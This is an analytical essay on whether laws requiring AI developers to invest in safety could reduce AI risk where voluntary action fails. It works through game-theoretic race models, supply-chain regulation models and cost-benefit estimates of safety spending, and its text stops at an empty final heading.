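# Whether Laws Requiring Safety Investment Can Reduce AI Risk Where Individual Action Fails

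## The argument for compelling AI developers to invest in safety

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that an AI developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause serious harm. It covers work such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, researching why models misbehave, and protecting them against theft and misuse. Developers still largely decide for themselves how much to invest. Several leading companies have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds little evidence of how well these measures work in the long run.

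Many people who worry about AI risk want governments to take that decision over. One proposal would have developers put a third of their AI research budgets into safety. The reasoning borrows from environmental policy: no driver or factory owner could clean the air alone, so governments compelled polluters to cut their emissions, and they should now compel AI developers in the same way. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

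1. Individuals acting alone change AI risk very little.
2. The cause lies in incentives, so good will does not cure it.
3. A government can define, set and enforce a minimum of safety investment.
4. More safety investment lowers the risk.
5. Climate policy shows that such laws work where private effort did not.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why voluntary effort falls short. The case for a law depends on premises 3 and 4, and if either is false, the law costs money and achieves little. Premise 5 supports the argument by analogy. The argument could hold without it, but would be much less persuasive.

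### Who counts as an individual

The word "individual" in premise 1 covers parties with very different amounts of power. A user or citizen can cancel a subscription, sign a letter or vote. An employee of an AI company can argue for caution internally, refuse work or quit, and has more leverage where skilled researchers are scarce. A single company controls only its own systems. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of OpenAI's safety policy, points out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own models, other developers might still release dangerous ones. If five developers each accounted for a fifth of the total risk, the most careful of them could remove a fifth at best. That is far more than any user could remove, but most of the risk would remain.

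Group size also affects whether people cooperate. David Hume observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people will not manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats this as an early statement of the general rule that cooperation gets harder as groups grow. There are far more than a thousand AI users, but frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are few enough to resemble the neighbours. Premise 1 is therefore more secure for users than for the companies that a mandate would bind.

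### Why good will might not be enough

Premise 2 relies on the standard economic concept of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a faulty car brake, which can injure pedestrians who never bought the car. Many AI harms are similar. When someone uses an image model to make fake intimate pictures of a real person, the harm to the victim doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

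A public good is something everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, and the research that produces it is very nearly one. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that one company's use of a tool for keeping AI systems under control doesn't leave less of it for others, and that rivals can easily copy such a tool once it is released. This makes the tool hard to profit from. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. A collective-action problem occurs when each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

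The difference between externalities and collective-action problems matters for policy. If unsafe AI hurt only outsiders, developers would lose nothing by skimping on safety, so they would have no selfish reason to organise against it. If it also hurts developers, they would gain from a binding agreement and might arrange one themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on free-riding finds both patterns in climate change. Nations last for centuries, so they would all be better off if all of them limited emissions. People alive today can pass much of the harm to later generations and may not lose by continuing to emit, which the entry calls worse than a collective-action problem. AI probably involves both patterns, in proportions that nobody has measured.

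A small table can show the collective-action problem. Two developers each choose whether to invest in safety or skimp on it and move faster. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to them, in arbitrary units.

| | B invests | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A skimps | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B invests, A gets 3 by investing and 4 by skimping. If B skimps, A gets 1 by investing and 2 by skimping. Skimping brings A 1 more in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way. Both skimp and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had invested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of the payoffs: cheating alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual cheating, which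 beats cooperating alone.

Companies don't have to be greedy to have the preferences in the table. A company that believes it would handle powerful AI better than its rival has a moral reason to stay ahead, so it can rank the outcomes the same way with good intentions. But premise 2 is slightly overstated, because a company that valued safety for its own sake at more than 1, enough to outweigh the temptation not to invest, would invest whatever its rival did. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are profit-seeking as a sort of worst case, but they don't find the assumption plausible and warn that treating companies this way can make them behave accordingly.

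A government can change this choice by fining companies that skimp. Skimping is worth 1 extra, so investing becomes the better choice if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is above 1. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a lone skimper gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by investing. If both companies skimp, each gets 0.5, and either could get 1 by investing instead. Both therefore invest and get 3 each, which leaves them better off than before the law. This is why a company can skimp while lobbying for a ban on skimping without contradicting itself. Askell and colleagues mention a similar case in which Microsoft, which sells facial recognition technology, asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in measures against its misuse.

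If inspectors catch only a quarter of skimpers, the fine has to exceed 4 to deter skimping, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10. These fines are large for this example, where a lone skimper earns only 4 in total. If both companies skimp and have no other assets, each can pay at most 2, so no fine will deter them unless the chance of detection exceeds 50 percent. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can recognise skimping, and less on the size of the fines. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on free-riding also describes penalties as exchanging one free-rider problem for a more tolerable one, because society has to spend resources on surveillance and punishment that would be unnecessary if everyone contributed willingly.

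### When a promise would do

All of this depends on the payoff of 4 for skimping alone. Suppose that skimping alone brings only 2, perhaps because customers leave a company with a bad safety record, or because a head start is worth little. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will invest. Investing is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while skimping is worth 2 whatever B does. A invests if *p* is above one half. In the original game, investing is worth 1 + 2*p* and skimping is worth 2 + 2*p*, so A does better by skimping however likely B is to invest.

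The altered game is an assurance game, or stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt*, an introductory essay on LessWrong, explains the name with two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each. Each hunts the stag only if he trusts the other to do so. The game has two stable outcomes, a good one in which everyone cooperates and a bad one in which no one does. Companies stuck in the bad outcome may need only credible evidence that the others will invest too, not compulsion. Open inspections or a published agreement could provide that evidence.

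Friedman says AI companies are playing a prisoner's dilemma, and quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who had been "dragging my feet" on AI until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Musk's remark fits the stag hunt at least as well, since he describes giving up restraint because he expected others to show none. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would have had reason to race even if everyone else held back.

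*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar argument about states. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma and lowers two of the payoffs, on the grounds that a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit and that winning it may not bring lasting dominance. In the resulting table, a state neither gains nor loses by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. This would count as a weak version of the same dilemma under the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma, so the revised payoffs alone give the two states little reason to hold back. The rest of the argument depends on the claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

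Askell and colleagues note that companies interact repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish betrayal, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. This weakens the case for compulsion, though very rapid AI progress would leave less time for it to happen. They also note that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would solve the stag hunt too, but not the reverse. Compulsion is therefore the safer choice for a government unsure which game it faces, though some of the enforcement may turn out to have been unnecessary.

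### What a law could require

A spending mandate legally requires developers to devote at least a set amount or share of their resources to safety. An outcome standard requires them to reach a set level of safety, whatever it costs. Under a safety levy, developers pay into a fund that others spend on safety. A tax charges developers for the risky activity and lets them choose between paying and changing what they do. With a subsidy, the public pays part of the cost of safety work. Liability makes developers compensate victims after harm occurs.

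Several of these could lead the two companies in the example to invest. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 for each company that invests works just as well as the fine, but taxpayers have to pay it every time, whereas a government rarely has to collect a fine that deters. Liability lowers the value of skimping by the damages a company expects to pay, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for a disaster on that scale, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the most harmful disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance through a body that the developers or their insurers own jointly, which would in effect force them all into a shared safety research programme.

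Premises 1 and 2 support a levy or a subsidy as well as a spending mandate, so the case for preferring a mandate has to rest on premises 3 and 4. It also matters which companies spend too little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to build products on it. In this supply chain, competition generally pushes the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the model provider may spend too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending. If this is right, requiring the same minimum from every company would be poorly targeted.

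### From industry cooperation to compulsion

Askell and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, start by noting that most industries already have reasons to be careful. Customers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones pay more for the safe ones, and accidents damage a firm's reputation. Courts make firms pay for injuries, and regulators fine firms that break the rules. Askell and colleagues think these outside pressures, which raise the minimum level of safety, are the most plausible reason why drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from reaching the market early.

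They expect each of these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and often the developer cannot either. Some harms spread so thinly that no court could hold one company responsible. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Competition makes matters worse, because when arriving first is worth a lot, companies have more to lose by spending time on safety. Formal race models, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces back to the economics of patent races, are attempts to quantify this effect. Seven years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats most of the diagnosis, including the unclear liability and the risk of relocation.

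The 2019 paper is far more cautious about remedies than the five premises are. It concedes that a first-mover advantage may not exist, and says it is an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective-action problem at all. It recommends joint research, more openness to oversight, rewards or penalties tied to high safety standards, and efforts to correct mistaken beliefs about the race. It treats legal penalties as only one incentive among several and does not mention a spending minimum. Its best example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants, and it suggests that the institute may work because a government regulator backs it. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reaches the similarly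 mixed conclusion that government regulation, markets and self-organised groups can each help, but none is likely to be enough alone.

*AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* (Juvshik, 2023) makes a much blunter case for compulsion. Tim Juvshik, a philosopher then at Clemson University, was responding to a March 2023 open letter in which thousands of researchers and technology leaders, including Musk, asked AI labs to pause the training of systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Nobody had the power to enforce such a pause. Juvshik compares the problem to a city subway that everyone wants and nobody wants to pay for. A company that stopped would give its rivals a lead, and those rivals would still share in the later benefits of safer AI. He concludes that regulation is often the only alternative where trust and good will fall short, and that it needs strong enforcement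 through federal oversight, heavy fines, the power to shut down experiments, and criminal charges in extreme cases.

The subway comparison is imprecise. Developers cannot withhold the benefit of lower risk from anyone, but they sell access to AI itself, which Juvshik calls a public good, and can turn away people who do not pay. His "often" also allows for exceptions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that managed shared resources such as fisheries without state regulation or private ownership, under conditions that included reliable information. Outsiders lack reliable information about AI developers, so the exception may not help much here, but it is an argument for making developers disclose information before making them spend money on safety.

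Juvshik also draws the comparison with climate change, as a warning. The Paris Agreement is voluntary and the United Nations cannot enforce it, so countries can free-ride on one another's cuts. This supports premise 2 but not premise 5, which needs cases in which binding laws succeeded. Other versions of the comparison have the same gap. Fortune (2024) reported that Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI, told a conference that solving climate change is the job of governments, not oil companies, but that is a view about who should act. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* credits inventors, activists and people who changed careers as well as governments, so it does not support the contrast between law and private effort. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in Resources, argues that without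 federal rules no AI company has an incentive to slow down, and calls on Congress to legislate. But it also lists carbon prices among the good ideas that the US federal government has never adopted.

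## What formal models predict with and without a required minimum

The two-company table in the previous section assumed that a company gains by skimping on safety. Formal models of AI races are attempts to derive that gain from assumptions about speed, danger and rewards. A few also include a legal minimum and predict how companies would respond. Most are solved for an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no company can gain by changing only its own. The models contain almost no data, so they are most useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

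### Why racing developers skimp

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential race model in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each developer has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. Each developer then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Precautions slow development, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety level. The developer with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

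Suppose two developers have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, each knows both numbers, and each regards defeat as no better than disaster. The weaker developer will drop its safety to zero if that lets it win. In this version of the game, the leader therefore can't choose a safety level above its lead in capability, here 0.2, without losing, so AI arrives with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

In the model, transparency about capabilities can make disaster more likely. If both capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third, so the average risk of disaster is two thirds. If neither developer knew either number, each would do best with a safety level of one half, and the risk would fall to one half. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly summarizes the 2016 result as showing that competition and knowing too much about a rival's progress both make catastrophe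 more likely.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the finish. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed and the risk goes up. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

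Both models support premise 2, because developers who fully understand the danger still spend too little on safety. But Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. That gives a single company more influence than premise 1 allows. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because a company can drop a promise when a rival pulls ahead, and a law is one way to make it binding.

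### When firms slow down unprompted

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the most capable system stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each extra unit of a firm's capability raises its profits by a proportion α, and each extra unit of its rival's lowers them by a smaller proportion β.

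In the simplest version of the model, a disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race, each firm's capability grows 1 − *g* faster than if both keep pace with safety. Each firm gains α from its own extra capability and loses β from its rival's, so racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of its profits. If λ is smaller than this, both firms prefer racing together, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study keeps them at the safe pace.

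If a firm instead expects its rival to race whatever happens, it loses the full (1 − *g*)α by slowing down, because its rival's capability rises either way. It will keep racing unless λ is above this higher threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.3, the firms race. At 0.9, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other, and both prefer the safe pace. Above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Even then, if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leading firm may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

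The middle range works like the stag hunt in the previous section, so firms stuck in a race may need only a reason to trust each other. This weakens premise 2 for dangers large enough to frighten the firms themselves. Trust doesn't help when the danger falls mostly on others, because the firms in this model count only their own lost profits.

Trust also depends on what firms can see. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that learn about a rival's model only when the rival deploys it. A cheating firm can then race in secret and build a lead that lasts after its rival finds out. If the danger is moderate, firms can sustain the safe pace only when cheating is discovered quickly, but if the danger is high enough, they can sustain it however long discovery takes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A law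 could require such evaluators without requiring any safety spending.

The 2016 model by Armstrong and his co-authors implies the opposite about transparency, because each developer chooses only once. Learning that a rival is close behind can then only make a developer cut corners. When developers can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge lets them punish cheating. AI companies release models every few months, which suggests that a model with repeated choices fits them better, unless progress becomes so fast that a single secret lead decides the outcome.

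Neither firm in this model chooses how fast safety knowledge grows, but a safety levy could plausibly speed it up by funding research. Faster safety progress widens the range of danger levels at which firms can keep to the safe pace and narrows the range in which they race. Even so, racing remains possible if the danger rises in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can develop capability.

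### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model of three labs to separate the causes of racing. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. The labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which racing labs cover this distance in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

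The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability. A single rule-maker acting for all three labs would accept a month of delay if it reduced this total by at least 0.0025, which compensates for receiving profits a month later. A racing lab would require a reduction of at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.0025, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning.

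With three labs, *Nr* is 0.0075, three times the rule-maker's figure, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan sets π at one half and κ at 0.075, so the contest for the prize adds 0.075. The total is 0.0825, or 33 times what the rule-maker requires. The table shows how the labs behave when Gan removes one cause at a time or adds a rule.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
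|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| They race, but finishing early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the same research share for all | 0.06% | 6% |
| They race, and each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |

Either removing the contest for the prize or making each lab count all the danger it adds brings risk most of the way to its level under the common rule. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk. That share is not a measurement, because Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest term therefore includes whatever the other causes can't explain. If the risk in the starting scenario is 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

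The last row of the table is the closest any of these models comes to testing a spending mandate. Multiplying the safety share by five removes 21 percentage points of risk, while limiting capability research removes 69 points with the safety share still at 5 percent. Extra safety spending does less partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns: five times the spending produces only about 1.6 times the learning. The labs also race faster, because a month of delay prevents less harm once safety spending is higher. In a related test, when Gan makes safety research more productive, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Premise 4 holds in this model, but a mandate that doesn't limit speed reduces risk by less than its size suggests.

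The comparison may make the mandate look worse than it is. In the model, customers bring the labs no income, so at a safety share of 25 percent the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research rather than serving customers. Real companies need that income and so could not speed up as much. A large enough mandate would also limit speed by itself, because a lab can't use the same chips for safety and capability research at the same time.

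Gan also calculates what one careful lab could do alone. If it cuts its capability research to the share under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of the one achieved when the rule binds all three labs. The rivals in Gan's model respond less than those in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and if the prize were small compared with the labs' other stakes, they could respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. Premise 1 is too strong for a company of this size, but the case for a rule that binds all three still holds.

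### How a weak floor can make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a legal minimum directly. Their companies are partners, not rivals. An upstream developer, G, builds a general-purpose model and brings it to safety level β0. A downstream firm, D, adapts the model to a particular use, such as medical screening, and brings the finished product to safety level β1. Safer products earn more, so revenue is *r*β1. G receives a share δ of it and D receives the rest. The payoffs are:

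U_G = δ*r*β1 − *c*0β0²

U_D = (1 − δ)*r*β1 − *c*1(β1 − β0)²

The squares mean each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the companies split revenue equally (δ = ½) and can't renegotiate, and that *r* = 2 and *c*0 = *c*1 = 1. G then earns β1 − β0², and D earns β1 − (β1 − β0)².

D moves last. If it adds an amount *x* to the safety of the model it receives, it earns an extra *x* and pays *x*², so it does best by adding 0.5. G anticipates this and knows that whatever it adds will carry through to the final product, so it also does best by adding 0.5. The product reaches a safety level of 1.0, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

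Now suppose the law requires D to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9. The product is already safer than that, but G can now invest nothing and rely on the law to make D supply all the safety. Adding the full 0.9 costs D 0.81 and leaves it 0.09, which is still better than closing down. G earns 0.9 instead of 0.75, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring.

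In this example, a floor below 0.75 has no effect, because G would lose more revenue by relying on it than it would save. Any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 makes the product less safe. Putting other floors into the same equations gives these results:

| Legal minimum | G's safety level | Final safety level | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for D only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
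| 1.3 for D only | 0.16 | 1.3 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 0.6 for G only | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 for G and 1.3 for D | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

A strict floor on D alone raises safety, but G takes all of D's profit by doing just enough to keep D in business. With floors on both companies, the product is safer than without a law and both earn more. They could not have reached this result by agreement, because once G had invested 0.6, D would earn 0.85 by stopping at 1.1 and only 0.81 by going on to 1.3 as promised. If D stopped at 1.1, G would earn 0.74, less than if it had never made the deal. The law makes D's promise believable, and both companies would be willing to pay something for it.

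Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor can also backfire with other numbers. With costs of this form, some floor on the downstream firm lowers safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The harmful floors are those just below the safety level that the product would reach without a law, and their range is wider when the upstream developer keeps more of the revenue. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors aimed mainly at the downstream firm again backfired, while floors that divided the burden roughly equally could benefit both companies.

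The proposals at issue would mostly bind developers of general-purpose models, so they resemble the row with a floor on G only. That floor raises safety and costs G almost nothing. A floor above about 1.37, however, would make G lose money and leave the market.

These floors are all outcome standards, and a spending mandate would have a different effect in the same equations. If the law made D spend at least 0.64 on its own safety work, D would add 0.8 to whatever it received from G. G could no longer shift its work onto D, so it would still choose 0.5, and the product would reach 1.3. Requiring spending has this advantage only if the money buys the safety that the equations assume. An outcome standard avoids that problem, provided inspectors can measure safety.

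### Why another model finds no backfiring

In the supply chain that Tsoy models, where firms build on a provider's AI model, a required minimum investment in safety never reduces safety. The firms might be travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training data.

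Each agency has a level of safety that suits its business, and adds whatever safety the provider's model lacks to reach it. When the provider invests more in safety, the agencies add less, but total safety doesn't fall. A legal minimum changes nothing if it is below the agencies' preferred level, but if it is above that level, it becomes their new target, and the provider invests at least as much as before.

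Much of the difference comes from when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer's model, they agree on how to split revenue before G invests, so G keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's, the provider invests first and bargains over its fee afterwards. A strict minimum then makes the provider's work more valuable, because an agency that would otherwise have to add the required safety itself will pay more for a model that already has much of it. Tsoy also points out that Laufer and colleagues assume a simple quadratic cost and do not model competition among downstream firms.

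In practice, payment terms may be set before or after an AI model is trained. A firm that rents an existing AI model pays after the provider has trained it, as in Tsoy's formal model. A long-term partnership may fix the division of revenue before the next AI model exists, which is closer to Laufer's. The risk that regulation backfires is therefore a reason to be careful about laws that regulate only the uses of AI, but a weaker objection to a required minimum for developers.

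Tsoy warns mainly that strict minimums reduce profits, so agencies may stop using AI and the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents also raise safety investment and lower profits, while subsidies raise both. Moderate requirements can leave the industry better off. In particular, when the agencies are already investing in safety, a modest minimum for the provider raises total profits, because the provider would otherwise invest too little.

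These results apply to ordinary accidents that become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, where a company's exit could have a different effect. A company that leaves an ordinary market takes a useful product with it, but its departure from a dangerous race could make everyone safer. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent with three racing labs and 53 percent with two. This reduction in risk would disappear if the company just moved to a country without the rule.

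### When dearer computing power or penalties do harm

A government could also try to slow developers down by making computing power more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. When developers have equal abilities, higher prices make the outcome safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does, because cutting everyone's computing power then reduces danger more than it reduces protection. If safety grows faster, higher prices make the outcome more dangerous.

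The risk also depends on the number of competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It also lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they spend enough of the extra on safety, but raises it when there are many. A tax on computing power could therefore lower the risk in a crowded market and raise it in one with few firms. A spending mandate at least directs the money towards safety.

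Penalties can also do harm if the behaviour they forbid was worth the risk. In *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019), safe developers pay an extra cost and move slowly, while unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose the prize is close, the cost of safety is negligible compared with it, and unsafe developers move twice as fast. Two unsafe developers then finish in half the time and, if *p* is the chance of a setback, earn on average 2(1 − *p*) times as much per month as two safe ones.

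When *p* is below 50 percent, developers do better on average by taking the risk, and a penalty would only hold back useful innovation. When *p* is between 50 and about 83 percent, a penalty helps, because each developer is tempted to take the risk even though both would earn more by being safe. When *p* is higher than that, developers choose safety without being forced.

In this calculation, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. That may be true of a start-up ruined by its own faulty product. If the product also harms strangers, the risk that society should tolerate is lower than one half, and it could be far lower for a catastrophe. The result is a good argument against applying the same minimum to every AI product, but it is little help in deciding whether frontier developers should face one.

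### What the models take for granted

The models make different predictions about how developers respond to danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk of disaster rules out racing at all times. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. Both models assume a disaster that hits everyone, but Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause, watch each other and start again, whereas the preemption model gives a large advantage to whoever deploys first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the benefit of winning, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to agree on a moratorium. The models alone cannot establish which of these situations AI developers are in.

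None of the models tests premise 4 either, because each assumes that more safety investment makes AI safer, and they differ only in how much safer. Gan's estimate for a 25 percent safety share, for example, assumes that half of all safety learning would happen without any dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Assuming instead that current safety research is mostly ineffective, or that it is close to a breakthrough, would give a very different answer from the same model.

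The other large assumption is that enforcement works. Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly and that fines are always high enough. Laufer's companies either meet the minimum or shut down, and Gan sets every lab's safety share directly. Companies in these three models cannot meet a requirement by relabelling existing or unrelated work as safety work. A real developer could report using a quarter of its computing power for safety without changing what its engineers do.

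## How much safety investment would be justified

A law that requires a minimum safety investment has to specify the amount, or at least its order of magnitude. The usual way to find it is cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the value of the harm it prevents. For AI, this analysis tests premise 4 by showing how effective safety spending would have to be for a mandate to be worth its cost.

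### What removing a 1 percent risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. If the danger would arrive within two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years at $5,000 a year each, which Jones puts at about 5 percent of GDP.

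The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the coronavirus pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent. But spending 5 percent of GDP would be justified only if it removed the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the limit would be 0.5 percent.

Jones's full model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. If people spend a share *x* of their income on reducing the risk, the risk that remains is:

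δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0e^(−*ax*)

Here δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and *a* is how quickly spending removes it. Each further dollar removes less than the one before. In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent over ten years, that half of it is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

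None of the effectiveness numbers comes from data on AI safety work, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending was at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65 percent of them, and averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the simple calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of ten years' income, so it counts ten years of spending as one. The simulations use the same equations, so the 65 percent figure is probably much too high.

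A break-even calculation avoids this problem. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness, it would lower a 1 percent risk by only about 0.03 points, which is too little, but it would lower a 5 percent risk by about 0.17 points, twice the break-even amount. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though the risk within one decade could be lower. Spending 1 percent of GDP is therefore easy to justify for someone who accepts the survey's figures, but hard to justify at the 1 percent risk Jones uses unless safety spending works better than the baseline assumes.

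One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Danial Lashkari notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that all AI investment in the United States was only about 1 percent of GDP. Even a law that set aside a third of developers' research budgets for safety would therefore provide much less than Jones has in mind. His calculation doesn't cover who should pay, but he has suggested a tax on the specialised chips that train AI, with the revenue going to safety research.

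### Whether people would pay this much

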